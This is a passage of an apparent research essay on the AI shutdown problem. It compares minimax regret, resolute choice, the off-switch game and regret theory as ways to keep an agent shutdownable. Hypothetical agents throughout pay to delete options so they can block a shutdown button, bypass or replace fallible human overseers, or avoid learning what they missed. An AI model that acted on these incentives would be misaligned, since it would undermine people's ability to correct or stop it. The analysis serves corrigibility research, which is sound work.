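This example doesn't test the agent's commitment to its plan, because minimax regret already favors leaving the button alone while the project is still available. The commitment would matter if the project disappeared for some other reason, such as another system taking it. Minimax regret, applied afresh, would then favor blocking, and only the commitment would stop the agent. A designer would need to be confident that the plan covered this situation and that the agent would stick to it.

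Resolute choice violates Thornley's Backward Induction condition, but a resolute agent isn't shortsighted in the way that worried him. It thinks ahead by deciding its later choices now instead of predicting them.

However, resoluteness also preserves the harmful reversals. In the handover example, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is to keep the handover and block the button. A resolute agent would carry out that plan, whereas an agent using backward induction would delete the handover and leave the button alone.

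### Whether lost options still count

The two agents differ partly in which alternatives they measure regret against. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) explicitly distinguishes the menu of plans the agent can still carry out from the menu it uses to compute regret. The second menu may include forgone opportunities, which are plans that the agent's own earlier actions have ruled out.

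Their example is a student with an exam in two days, who doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. With numbers that fit their conditions, studying on both days yields 6 if the exam is hard and 0 if it is easy. Playing and then studying yields 3 either way. Playing on both days yields 2 if the exam is hard and 5 if it is easy. The worst regrets of the three plans are 5, 3 and 4 respectively, so the student plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. By then, studying on both days is no longer possible. If she leaves that option out of the comparison, studying has a worst regret of 2 and playing has 1, so she plays again. If she still includes it, the worst regrets are 3 and 4, so she studies as planned.

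Halpern and Leung prove this result in general. If the agent always computes regret against the same menu and learns nothing new, a plan that is among the best at the start stays among the best for as long as it is feasible. At the button, such an agent gains nothing by deleting the project. If it deleted the project for the fee of 1, its worst regret would be 11 for leaving the button alone and 13 for blocking, so it would still leave the button alone.

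Halpern and Leung mention an intermediate case, an agent that predicts its later choices correctly but still measures regret against plans it knows it won't follow. When this agent considers deleting the project, it counts the 20 it could get by starting the project, although it knows it won't start it. Keeping the project has a worst regret of 10, and deleting it has a worst regret of 12 plus the fee, so the agent keeps the project. Hayashi's agents count only the plans they would carry out. Backward induction therefore undoes the protection only if the agent also leaves the plans it won't follow out of its regret calculation.

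| Type of agent | With the risky project (blocking costs 2) | With the handover (blocking costs 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts its choices and counts only plans it would carry out | Pays up to 3 to delete the project, then blocks | Pays up to 2 to delete the handover, then leaves the button alone |
| Predicts its choices but counts every plan still open | Keeps the project and leaves the button alone | Keeps the handover and blocks |
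| Always counts forgone options | Leaves the button alone | Blocks |
| Resolute | Leaves the button alone | Blocks |

If forgone options count, the agent needs a reliable record of everything it could once have done, and the designer has to decide when that record begins. If the agent could restart itself or pass its task to a fresh copy, the restarted agent or the copy might have no record of the project and block the button.

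Once the comparison menu is fixed, the agent's choices may no longer count as menu-dependent. The agent judges everything against the same benchmarks, 8 if the humans intend to press and 20 if they don't. Its ranking no longer changes when its options do, so from then on it satisfies Option Set Independence. It remains outside the First Theorem only because it doesn't assign a probability to a press. A designer could write in the two benchmarks directly and do without the project.

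The benchmarks would also affect everything else the agent did. Suppose it could save its work before a possible shutdown, which would lower its utility by 1 if no press was coming and raise it by 5 if one was. Leaving the button alone would have a worst regret of 11 if the agent saved and 10 if it didn't, so it wouldn't save. The agent leaves the button alone because it neglects the possibility of a press, and the same neglect makes it bad at preparing for one.

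### What consistency requires

Most agents learn something between planning and acting, and new information can make an agent abandon its plan even if it counts every forgone option. In a variation on the exam example, Halpern and Leung let the student learn after the first day whether the exam will be hard or easy, while its length stays uncertain. At the start, she prefers to play and then study. After the first day, she prefers to play again, whether she learns that the exam will be hard or easy. An agent that planned to leave its button alone could likewise change its mind, whatever it learned about the humans' intentions. To rule this out, its beliefs must satisfy a condition called rectangularity, which roughly means that it can combine any of its beliefs about what it will learn with any of its beliefs about what would follow. Halpern and Leung say such conditions often fail in practice.

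Suppose an agent looks only at its remaining options, and picks Leave from a menu of three but Prevent once the project is gone. Hayashi shows that in some sequence of choices, this agent will plan one thing and do another. Requiring its plans and later choices to agree in every possible sequence rules out menu dependence. Under this requirement, an agent that minimizes regret must maximize expected utility at every step after the first, and at the first step too if no information arrives in between. Such an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, so it can't escape the theorems through menu dependence. A designer who wants menu dependence must therefore accept an agent that either doesn't always follow its own plans or considers options it no longer has.

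The axioms that Lim and Park proposed in 2026 might look like a way around this, since they describe a form of minimax regret that is dynamically consistent. The agent assigns a probability μ(z) to each piece of data z it might see, and has a set of possible beliefs Q(z) that it would use after seeing it. It then minimizes

Σ μ(z) × (highest expected regret over the beliefs in Q(z)).

Suppose the operators will announce either that they have no plans to press the button or that they might press it. The agent would put the probability of a press between 0 and 0.4 after the first announcement, and between 0.6 and 1 after the second. It would then block if the cost of blocking were below 2.9 in the first case, or below 7.1 in the second. If blocking costs 5, the agent plans to block only after the second announcement, and it will still want to follow that plan when the time comes.

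This requires the agent to have probabilities for what it will hear, though not for what the humans intend. It also requires menu independence among options whose payoffs depend only on the data. Most importantly for the button, the agent is guaranteed to stay consistent when it gains information but not when it loses options, because it still measures regret against the options it has after the data arrive. If it has nothing to learn and its beliefs are unrestricted, the formula is ordinary minimax regret, and the agent will still give up some payoff to delete the project.

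### When fewer options are better

So far, the agent has deleted an option only to change what it does at the button. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) describes an agent that can want fewer options even when its later choice will stay the same. This agent has a single probability distribution, and it values a menu at the expected payoff of its choice minus K times the expected regret, where K measures how much it minds regret. In Sarver's example, a diner chooses between restaurants before knowing what she will feel like eating. There are two equally likely cases. In one, beef is worth 4 to her and chicken 1, and in the other, beef is worth 2 and chicken 4. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3, but one that serves both is worth 3 − K. She would order beef at either, but if chicken is on the menu, she may regret not ordering it.

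Sarver's agent has a single probability distribution, so it chooses from any given menu exactly as an expected utility maximizer would. Adding the project therefore gives no protection at the button, but the agent still has a reason to edit its menu. If the button is as likely to be pressed as not, Leave is worth 5 on average, Prevent 8 and the project 7.5, so the agent chooses Prevent with or without the project. But its expected regret from Prevent is 6 if the project is available and 1 if it isn't, so it would give up as much as 5K in expected utility to delete the project. It would then give up as much as another K to delete Leave, since that would remove its last source of regret.

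The same motive can also benefit the humans. If the probability of a press is 0.1 and there is no project, Leave is worth 9 and Prevent is worth 8, so the agent leaves the button alone. It would also accept a loss of up to 0.8K to get rid of its means of blocking. A designer who removed those means would benefit the agent, but only because it already preferred not to block.

The agent might regret having deleted the option. Sarver finds that regret over the choice of menu weakens the preference for smaller menus without eliminating it. If the agent gives weight K₀ to regretting its choice of menu and K₁ to regretting its choice from the menu, it acts as if K were K₁/(1 + K₀). With both weights at 1, it would give up half as much to delete the project as it would if it never regretted its choice of menu.

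Regret over the choice of menu plays much the same role here as forgone options do in Halpern and Leung's account. Limited menus are also better in other models of regret. In *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, Irons and Hepburn (2007) find that adding options beyond a certain number makes a regretful searcher worse off.

A variant of Sarver's model looks more promising for the button. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, describe people who expect to regret other choices but not the default. As the menu grows, they become more inclined to take the default. A designer could make Leave the default. With even odds of a press and K equal to 1, the agent would value Leave at 5, Prevent at 8 − 6 = 2 and the project at 7.5 − 6.5 = 1, so it would leave the button alone. With K at 1.5, it would do so even if blocking didn't lower its payoff. Exempting Leave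 from regret thus removes the limit that ordinary minimax regret has in that case.

But the incentive to edit the menu returns. If K is 1 and the agent values menus as Sarver's agent does, the menu with the project is worth 5 to it and the menu without the project at least 7. It would give up as much as 2, and possibly more, to delete the project, and would then block. The exemption could also make the agent less useful. If doing nothing is the default everywhere, an agent with many good options may do nothing at all. To avoid this, the designer would have to confine the exemption to choices about the button and specify in advance which choices those are.

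### Whether the agent would avoid learning what it missed

An agent that follows standard minimax regret has no reason to avoid finding out what it missed, because the rule uses the whole payoff table, whatever the agent later observes. Hayashi makes the same point about an investor who has sold a stock. The model doesn't include whether the investor keeps watching the price.

The analysis changes if regret depends on what the agent learns. In *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone 2005), the agent compares its payoff with its best estimate of what another choice would have yielded, and it dislikes falling short more than it likes coming out ahead. Suppose that shortfalls count double, that these comparisons matter as much as the payoff, that a press has a probability of one half, and that the agent has given up 2 to block the button. If it never learns what the humans intended,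 it compares its payoff of 8 with the average of 5 from leaving the button alone, and comes out 3 ahead. If it does learn, it is either 8 ahead or 2 behind, which averages 2 when the shortfall counts double. Staying ignorant is therefore better by 1. Anything the agent gives up to stay ignorant lowers both its payoff and its lead over the alternative, so it would give up as much as 0.5.

An agent that leaves the button alone can't avoid regret in this way, because blocking yields the same payoff in both states and the agent always knows what it would have received. This makes the agent slightly more willing to block. If the humans never reveal their intentions, it blocks at any cost below about 5.6. If they always reveal them afterwards, the threshold is 5, the same as for an agent without regret.

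Krähmer and Stone also find that an agent avoiding information can stick with its earlier choices even when the evidence favors switching, because switching would reveal how much it lost by its first choice. An agent that had disabled its button might be slow to restore it for this reason. The agent also has an opposing tendency to make up for a missed opportunity by choosing something similar the second time, but avoiding information outweighs this when little depends on the second decision.

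The evidence that people behave this way is fairly good. Krähmer and Stone report that expected feedback affects people's choices in most experiments, although one on tax reporting found no effect. They also describe a study of two Dutch lotteries. In one, the winning numbers are postcodes, so people who don't play may learn from their neighbors that they would have won. Anticipated regret predicted who played that lottery, but not who played the ordinary state lottery.

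A designer doesn't have to reproduce this in an artificial agent. But if the agent's regret does depend on what it learns, the designer can't just promise to tell it afterwards whether the humans had intended to press the shutdown button. The agent would have a reason to avoid the message, so the designer would also have to prevent it from doing so.

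## Minimax regret when the agent can defer to a human

In the examples so far, carrying on is worth 10 to the agent whether or not the humans want it to stop. Shutdown is therefore simply a loss, and the agent learns nothing about the value of its work from the humans' decision. The case for minimax regret is strongest when the agent is instead trying to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The human's decision then gives the agent useful information, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone even if disabling it would carry no penalty.

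### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action, and a human has an off switch. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's, but only the human knows U.

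A rational human allows the action exactly when U isn't negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, and no other move can do better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never has a reason to disable the switch, and that it strictly prefers to wait if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Neth (2025) discusses an example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average.

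All this requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting gives the robot a mixture of acting and switching off, which on average can't be better than the better of the two. Thornley's theorems are closer to this case, since his agent treats the press as a chance event with probability f, g or h. The off-switch game is closer to Thorstad's reply to the theorems, which treats a request for shutdown as evidence.

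### When the human makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human. If it already knows the right answer, the human's decision can only make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

For a robot that is uncertain, they work out the trade-off exactly when its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and C the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

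Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value, so the first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human is perceptive. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled by chance. As the robot becomes more confident, σ² shrinks, and eventually the second term exceeds the first.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the bell-curve assumption and show that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth the average gain from good actions that the human allows, minus the average loss from bad ones that the human allows.

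Even a small chance that Alice is mistaken can stop Rob from deferring. In another version of Neth's example, Rob thinks the booking's value lies between −10 and 90, and is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob books without deferring. Neth points out that Rob would still be happy to hear her opinion. Deferring differs from learning because it removes the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway.

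In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have the robot learn the human's utility from noisy comparisons. They prove that if the human errs, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to defer but not sufficient. In 1,000 simulations with 30 comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred.

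Some of the human's apparent errors may not be mistakes. The follow-up paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently the next time. Most preference data for language models comes from such forced choices.

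### Deference that doesn't fade

Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the human decides wrongly with probability e in either case. With e at 10%, the regrets are:

| Option | Payoff if good | Payoff if bad | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Propose and wait | 9 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

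In general, the worst regret from waiting is 20e, so the robot waits when e is below one half and switches itself off when e is above it.

An expected utility maximizer that is 99% sure the action is good gets 9.7 from acting and 9.9 − 10.1e from waiting. It stops waiting once e passes about 2%, and this threshold falls as the agent grows more confident.

| Confidence that the action is good | Expected utility robot waits if e is below | Minimax regret robot waits if e is below |
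|---|---|---|
| 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Certain | Never waits | Never waits |

This is an advantage because an expected utility maximizer stops deferring in exactly the worrying case, when it is confident and mistaken. Neth complains that, with unreliable humans, the robot's willingness to be switched off depends on its prior beliefs, which may be as hard to specify correctly as its goals. Under minimax regret, the strength of those beliefs doesn't matter. Benavoli and colleagues ask whether designers could choose priors that favor deferring. In this example, minimax regret amounts to fixing such a prior at two thirds, the value at which an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent between acting and switching off.

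The robot doesn't need to know the human's exact error rate, e, either. If it knows only an upper limit on e, its worst regret from waiting is 20 times that limit, so it waits as long as the limit is below one half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested looking for robot policies that are robust to a whole class of human behavior, and this is one. But the robot does need some limit, because if it treats human error as another state of nature with no probability attached, waiting has a worst regret of 20, and the robot switches itself off.

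The threshold of one half comes from these payoffs. For an action worth G or −B, the robot waits if e is below the ratio of the smaller of G and B to the larger. This threshold matters most when G is larger than B, because the robot then acts without asking if e is above it. In Neth's hotel example, where the value runs from −10 to 90, the threshold is 10/90, or about 11%. That is still nine times the error rate that Neth's expected utility maximizer would tolerate. But if an action were worth 1,000 or −10, the robot would bypass a human who was wrong more than 1% of the time.

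Randomizing does less harm here than it did with the blocked button. At an error rate of 10%, a robot that can randomize waits 91% of the time and switches itself off 9% of the time, so the human never loses control. If the payoffs are reversed, so that the action is worth 20 or −10, the robot acts without permission 9% of the time instead of switching itself off.

A robot that can't randomize can end up deferring to a human it has nothing to learn from. Suppose the human presses the switch at random two thirds of the time, whatever the action is worth. Waiting then has a worst-case regret of about 6.7, against 10 for switching off, so the robot waits. It does so because the human's random presses hedge between acting and switching off, which the robot can't do itself. Deference by such a robot is therefore weak evidence that it is responding to human judgment.

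The regret robot also defers when acting would be worth more on average. At an error rate of 10%, if the action is good 99% of the time, waiting for approval is worth 8.9 on average and acting is worth 9.7. If each question takes human time worth 5, waiting is worth only 3.9, and the robot still asks. It would do the same if the chance of harm were one in a million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it can produce, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

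### When deference ends

Once the robot rules out the bad state, acting has no regret and waiting has a regret of 10e, so the robot stops waiting for any human who ever makes mistakes. The highest error rate it tolerates drops suddenly from 50% to zero.

A designer's error could have the same effect. If the robot's list of possibilities omits the way its action is harmful, the robot never defers about that harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that we should want a system to accept correction even when its code contains some errors, and deference that comes from uncertainty doesn't guarantee this. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Minimax regret doesn't require a good prior, but it still requires a complete list of possibilities.

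The robot might also try to rule out the bad state. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that, besides acting, waiting or switching off, the robot can refuse to be shut down, find out what it needs to know about human preferences, and then act on its own conclusions. Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch game, replied that a robot that starts with weak beliefs and refines them gradually would eventually let itself be switched off. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that other sources of information might give the robot a reason to disable its switch first and decide afterwards.

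Minimax regret makes this problem worse. Suppose the robot can disable the switch, investigate, which lowers its utility by k, and then act only if the action is good. Its regret is k in both states, compared with 20e for asking the human. At an error rate of 10%, it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to investigate instead of asking. An expected utility maximizer that was 99% sure would give up only 0.2, because it would expect to learn little. Minimax regret ignores the robot's confidence, so the robot keeps asking the human, but it will also give up more to replace the human with its own research.

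The advantage in the table depends on the robot discarding its evidence. If it instead uses Halpern and Leung's weights, and sees evidence that is 99 times as likely when the action is good, the bad state's weight falls to 1/99. Acting then has a weighted regret of about 0.2 and waiting has 10e, so the robot stops waiting at an error rate of about 2%, just as the expected utility maximizer does. A robot keeps some of the advantage if it knows only that the action is between 90% and 99.9% likely to be good, and minimizes its maximum expected regret. It defers as an expected utility maximizer would at 90% confidence, the lowest in the range, and so tolerates an error rate of 18%.

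A robot that doesn't learn may also ignore the answer. For example, the robot proposes the action worth 20 or −10 if e is below one half. If the human says no, the action might still be good, because humans sometimes err. A robot that starts in complete ignorance and updates each of its beliefs separately remains completely ignorant. If it can still disable the switch, it goes ahead, because its worst regret is 10 for going ahead and 20 for stopping. The human's decision therefore has to take effect without the robot's cooperation, or the robot has to be resolute. The robot would also stop if it weighted the evidence and the human erred less than a third of the time.

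### When the robot knows more than the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In the paper's example, a robot has code for deleting files from the human's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows which version the code was written for.

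| Computer | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code.

Minimax regret makes no difference to the robot with legacy code. On version 1.0, running the code yields 3, whereas asking yields 0 because the human refuses. On version 2.0, both yield −1. Running the code is at least as good as asking in every state, so, as with free blocking, no menu can make a regret minimizer strictly prefer to ask.

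*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a more troubling case. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which its operator can't see. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and would approve the retrieval, since it looks worthwhile at those odds. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty. Because asking wouldn't change the outcome, the robot goes ahead and the stack falls. A regret minimizer would do the same, for the same reason. Tong studies a remedy in which the operator treats the question itself as a warning.

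### A bolder plan that nobody can approve

The earlier action is again worth 10 or −20, and the human knows which but errs 10% of the time. The robot now also has a riskier plan, worth 40 in the good state and −60 in the bad one. It can carry out this plan but can't propose it for approval, perhaps because the opportunity would be gone before anyone could review it.

| Option | Payoff if good | Payoff if bad | Regret if good | Regret if bad | Worst regret |
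|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Propose the action and wait | 9 | −2 | 31 | 2 | 31 |
| Carry out the bold plan | 40 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The robot now takes the original action without asking. Waiting has a worst regret of 30 + 10e, which exceeds 30 for any error rate above zero, so a human who errs once in a million decisions is no longer worth consulting. As with the added options at the button, the robot never uses the new plan, but the plan puts the worst regret of every modest option in the good state, where the human can only get in the way. (An expected utility maximizer that was 99% sure would carry out the bold plan itself, so the regret rule is still the less dangerous of the two.)

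Suppose the robot can also propose the bold plan and wait for the human's decision. With an error rate e, the worst regret of this option is 60e. At an error rate of 10%, the option yields 36 or −6, and its worst regret is 6. The robot chooses it whenever e is below one half, so adding this option completely restores deference.

This suggests a design condition that any plan good enough to set the benchmark in some state should have a version the robot can submit for approval. The condition is not always necessary. In this example, a plan that can't be proposed does no harm if it is worth less than 30 − 10e in the good state. But a large downside doesn't make a plan harmless. A scheme worth 40 in the good state and −1,000,000 otherwise would end deference just as the bold plan does, even though the robot would never try it. A capable robot could think of many such schemes, and some couldn't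 be proposed because they work only if the human doesn't know about them.

Letting the robot decide beforehand whether to delete the bold plan can help. Suppose it uses backward induction and counts only plans it would carry out. It predicts that it will bypass the human if it keeps the plan and wait otherwise. At an error rate of 10%, it would accept a loss of up to 8.5 to delete the plan, so this time the incentive to edit the menu favors the human.

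Another solution is to leave out of the comparison any plan the agent couldn't get permission for. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies a household robot that doesn't know which side effects its user would mind, such as dirtying a carpet or leaving a door open. The robot may ask one question about up to k features of the house, and uses minimax regret to choose it. The regret calculation includes only plans that change at most k of the uncertain features, so the robot could have requested every permission they need. This would exclude the bold plan. The design's safety comes from a separate rule that the robot may not change anything the user hasn't approved, so a mistake in the regret calculation would only make its question less useful.

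### Minimax over candidate utility functions

Maximin, which ranks options by their worst payoff instead of their worst regret, is immune to the bold plan but far less useful in the off-switch game. The worst payoff there is −20 from acting, −20e from waiting and 0 from switching off, so a maximin robot switches itself off if the human ever errs. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two rules for a system that questions a user about what to optimize. The policies chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best achievable result than those chosen by maximin.

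One proposal for low-impact AI uses maximin deliberately for its caution. The designer gives the AI a set of candidate utility functions, each shifted so that the result expected from immediate shutdown has utility zero. The AI then picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the candidates is highest. It acts only if doing so has at least as much expected utility as shutting down under every candidate. If the set contains both a utility function and its exact opposite, the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down.

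Such an AI can still learn in principle. Suppose there are two candidates, and the best outcome under each is worth 5 under that candidate and 0 under the other. A compromise is worth 3 under both. With no evidence, the AI picks the compromise. If it will see a signal that identifies the right candidate 75% of the time, following the signal is worth 3.75 on average under either candidate, so the AI follows it. But the guarantee of low impact depends on the quality of the information the AI starts with, and the more it starts with, the less it can learn from later evidence about which candidate is right.

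The proposal also includes an attempt at corrigibility, meaning that the AI accepts correction and shutdown. The AI maximizes

ε × E[u] + (lowest expected utility across the candidates),

where u is the utility function for its task and ε is a small number. If people are less likely to press the shutdown button when u is correct, the best policy pursues u less vigorously after a press. This assumes that the AI already treats a press as evidence against u, and that its earlier observations haven't made that evidence redundant. Nor does it ensure that the AI shuts down. By the time of the press, the AI may have lowered some candidate's utility in pursuit of u, and its best next step might be to stay on and repair the damage.

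## Regret theory with known probabilities and cyclic preferences

Minimax regret changes what an agent does with the shutdown button only if the agent lacks a probability for something outside its control. Regret theory doesn't have this restriction. David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed it in 1982 to explain why people's choices depart from expected utility. An agent that follows regret theory uses the probability of every state, but its preferences can be cyclic, which violates Transitivity, the condition that links the steps of Thornley's First Theorem.

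Suppose option a yields a(s) in state s, option b yields b(s), and the state has probability p(s). The agent prefers a to b exactly when

Σ p(s) × ψ(a(s), b(s)) > 0.

The function ψ(x, y) measures how glad or sorry the agent is to get x when the other option would have given it y. It rises with x and falls with y, and ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so the agent is as sorry to get the worse of two outcomes as it would be glad to get the better one. If ψ(x, y) is the utility of x minus the utility of y, the rule reduces to expected utility.

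Regret theory can explain the usual departures from expected utility only if large regrets count more than proportionally. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then ψ(x, z) must be larger than ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z). The calculations below use a simple function with this property, which squares the difference and keeps its sign, so being 2 ahead counts as 4 and being 2 behind counts as −4.

Take three equally likely states and three options, A = (1, 2, 3), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (3, 1, 2).

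| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |
| B against C | −1 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| C against A | +4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In each comparison, the preferred option is slightly worse in two states and much better in the third.

Each of the three options, taken alone, gives an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3. Thornley's framework would count them as a single lottery if these numbers were all that mattered about a trajectory. So regret theory needs information that his lotteries leave out, namely what each option yields in each state.

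### With two outcomes there is no cycle

At the button, this extra information turns out not to matter. Suppose first that there are only two outcomes, carrying on (U) and shutting down (P). Let v be the probability that the agent would carry on if it chose Prevent but shut down if it chose Leave, and let w be the probability of the reverse, where blocking provokes a press that wouldn't otherwise have come. In every other state the two actions have the same outcome, and ψ is zero. The comparison of Prevent with Leave is therefore

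v × ψ(U, P) + w × ψ(P, U) = (v − w) × ψ(U, P).

But v − w equals g − f, the difference that blocking makes to the agent's chance of carrying on. With press probabilities of 0.1 after Prevent, 0.3 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause, Prevent has an advantage of 0.2 × ψ(U, P) over Leave and 0.8 × ψ(U, P) over Cause, and Leave has an advantage of 0.6 × ψ(U, P) over Cause. The agent therefore chooses Prevent if it prefers carrying on, and Cause if it prefers shutting down, since every sign then flips.

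The shape of ψ doesn't matter here because there is only one size of regret. How often blocking backfires doesn't matter either, as long as f and g stay the same. This is a disadvantage compared with minimax regret, under which even a tiny chance that blocking backfires could lead the agent to leave the button alone.

Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear theory, also from 1982, gives a more general version of this result. It compares lotteries directly, weighting each pair of outcomes by the product of their probabilities:

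φ(X, Y) = Σ p(x) × q(y) × ψ(x, y), summed over every outcome x of X and y of Y.

U and P can themselves be lotteries over many trajectories. If ψ ignores which action the agent took at the button, multiplying out gives φ(Prevent, Leave) = (g − f) × φ(U, P), because the terms that compare U with U and P with P cancel. By the same algebra, any agent of this kind satisfies Better Chances. It can have many cycles in its other preferences and still block the button whenever it prefers U to P.

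Thornley doubted that violating Transitivity could keep an agent shutdownable, and he seems to be right about regret theory. The First Theorem's conclusion follows in regret theory even without Transitivity. The three actions tie only if φ(U, P) is zero, for example because the regret function gives no weight to comparisons between lifespans.

Regret theory also does little to avoid the other two theorems. It produces cycles only among risky options. When two outcomes are certain, ψ(x, y) is positive exactly when x is better than y, so the agent ranks such outcomes transitively. Thornley's fact-discovering agent gives up 50 facts now to stay running and find 101 later. It compares only certain trajectories, so it would make the same trade under regret theory.

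### When blocking lowers the payoff

If blocking lowers the agent's payoff, there are more than two outcomes, and the shape of ψ starts to matter. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and Prevent always works and yields 10 − c. With squared regrets, the agent blocks if

g × (10 − c)² > (1 − g) × c².

| Probability of an intended press | Blocks below this cost: expected utility | Squared regret | Minimax regret |
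|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 7.5 | 5 |

Aversion to large regrets makes the agent resist an unlikely press more strongly, because squaring widens the gap between the large regret of a shutdown it could have prevented and the small regret of a wasted precaution. The same aversion makes the agent somewhat easier to stop when a press is likely. Raising the differences to a power higher than two moves the thresholds further toward 5. In the limit the rule behaves like minimax regret, so the two theories are more similar than their treatment of probability suggests.

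### Why transitive regret collapses into expected utility

A designer might hope to keep the sensitivity to regret and get rid of the cycles. With the additive formula, this is impossible, and the example of A, B and C nearly proves it. Replace 1, 2 and 3 with any three outcomes z, y and x, from worst to best. Each of the three comparisons then has the same total,

ψ(x, z) − ψ(x, y) − ψ(y, z).

The preferences cycle in one direction if this is positive and in the other if it is negative. They avoid a cycle only if it is zero for every choice of x, y and z, which means that ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z). If we fix some outcome r and define u(x) as ψ(x, r), then ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and the theory reduces to expected utility.

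Cycles can arise even if the agent doesn't add up its regrets. In *Transitive regret*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) let the agent work out its regret in each state and then evaluate the resulting distribution of regrets in almost any way, as long as more regret is worse. They showed that if such an agent's preferences are transitive, they are expected utility preferences. A regret-based agent therefore either has cyclic preferences or maximizes expected utility, and Thornley's theorems were designed to cover the second case.

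The first step of their proof is that the agent must be indifferent between any two options with the same probability distribution, as A, B and C have. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) gives two counterexamples to this step as originally stated. In the first, the agent doesn't weakly prefer any option to any other, or even to itself. It satisfies transitivity trivially, because it has no preferences to chain together. In the second, the agent weakly prefers each option to itself and to nothing else. Both agents violate Completeness.

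In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal accept the point about completeness and restate the step with all of its assumptions. They say completeness and monotonicity were implicit, since the main theorem already assumed them. They also concede that, under the notion of continuity they had in mind, the conclusion of the step follows so directly that they had in effect assumed it. But they point to a separate proof that uses a different notion of continuity, so the main theorem still holds.

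For economists, this is mostly a technical refinement. It matters a little more for the shutdown problem, because Completeness is the condition Thornley was most hopeful about violating. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent that is regret-based, transitive and incomplete. Still, the agents in the counterexamples are no use as designs, because they have no preference between good and bad work, as well as none about the button.

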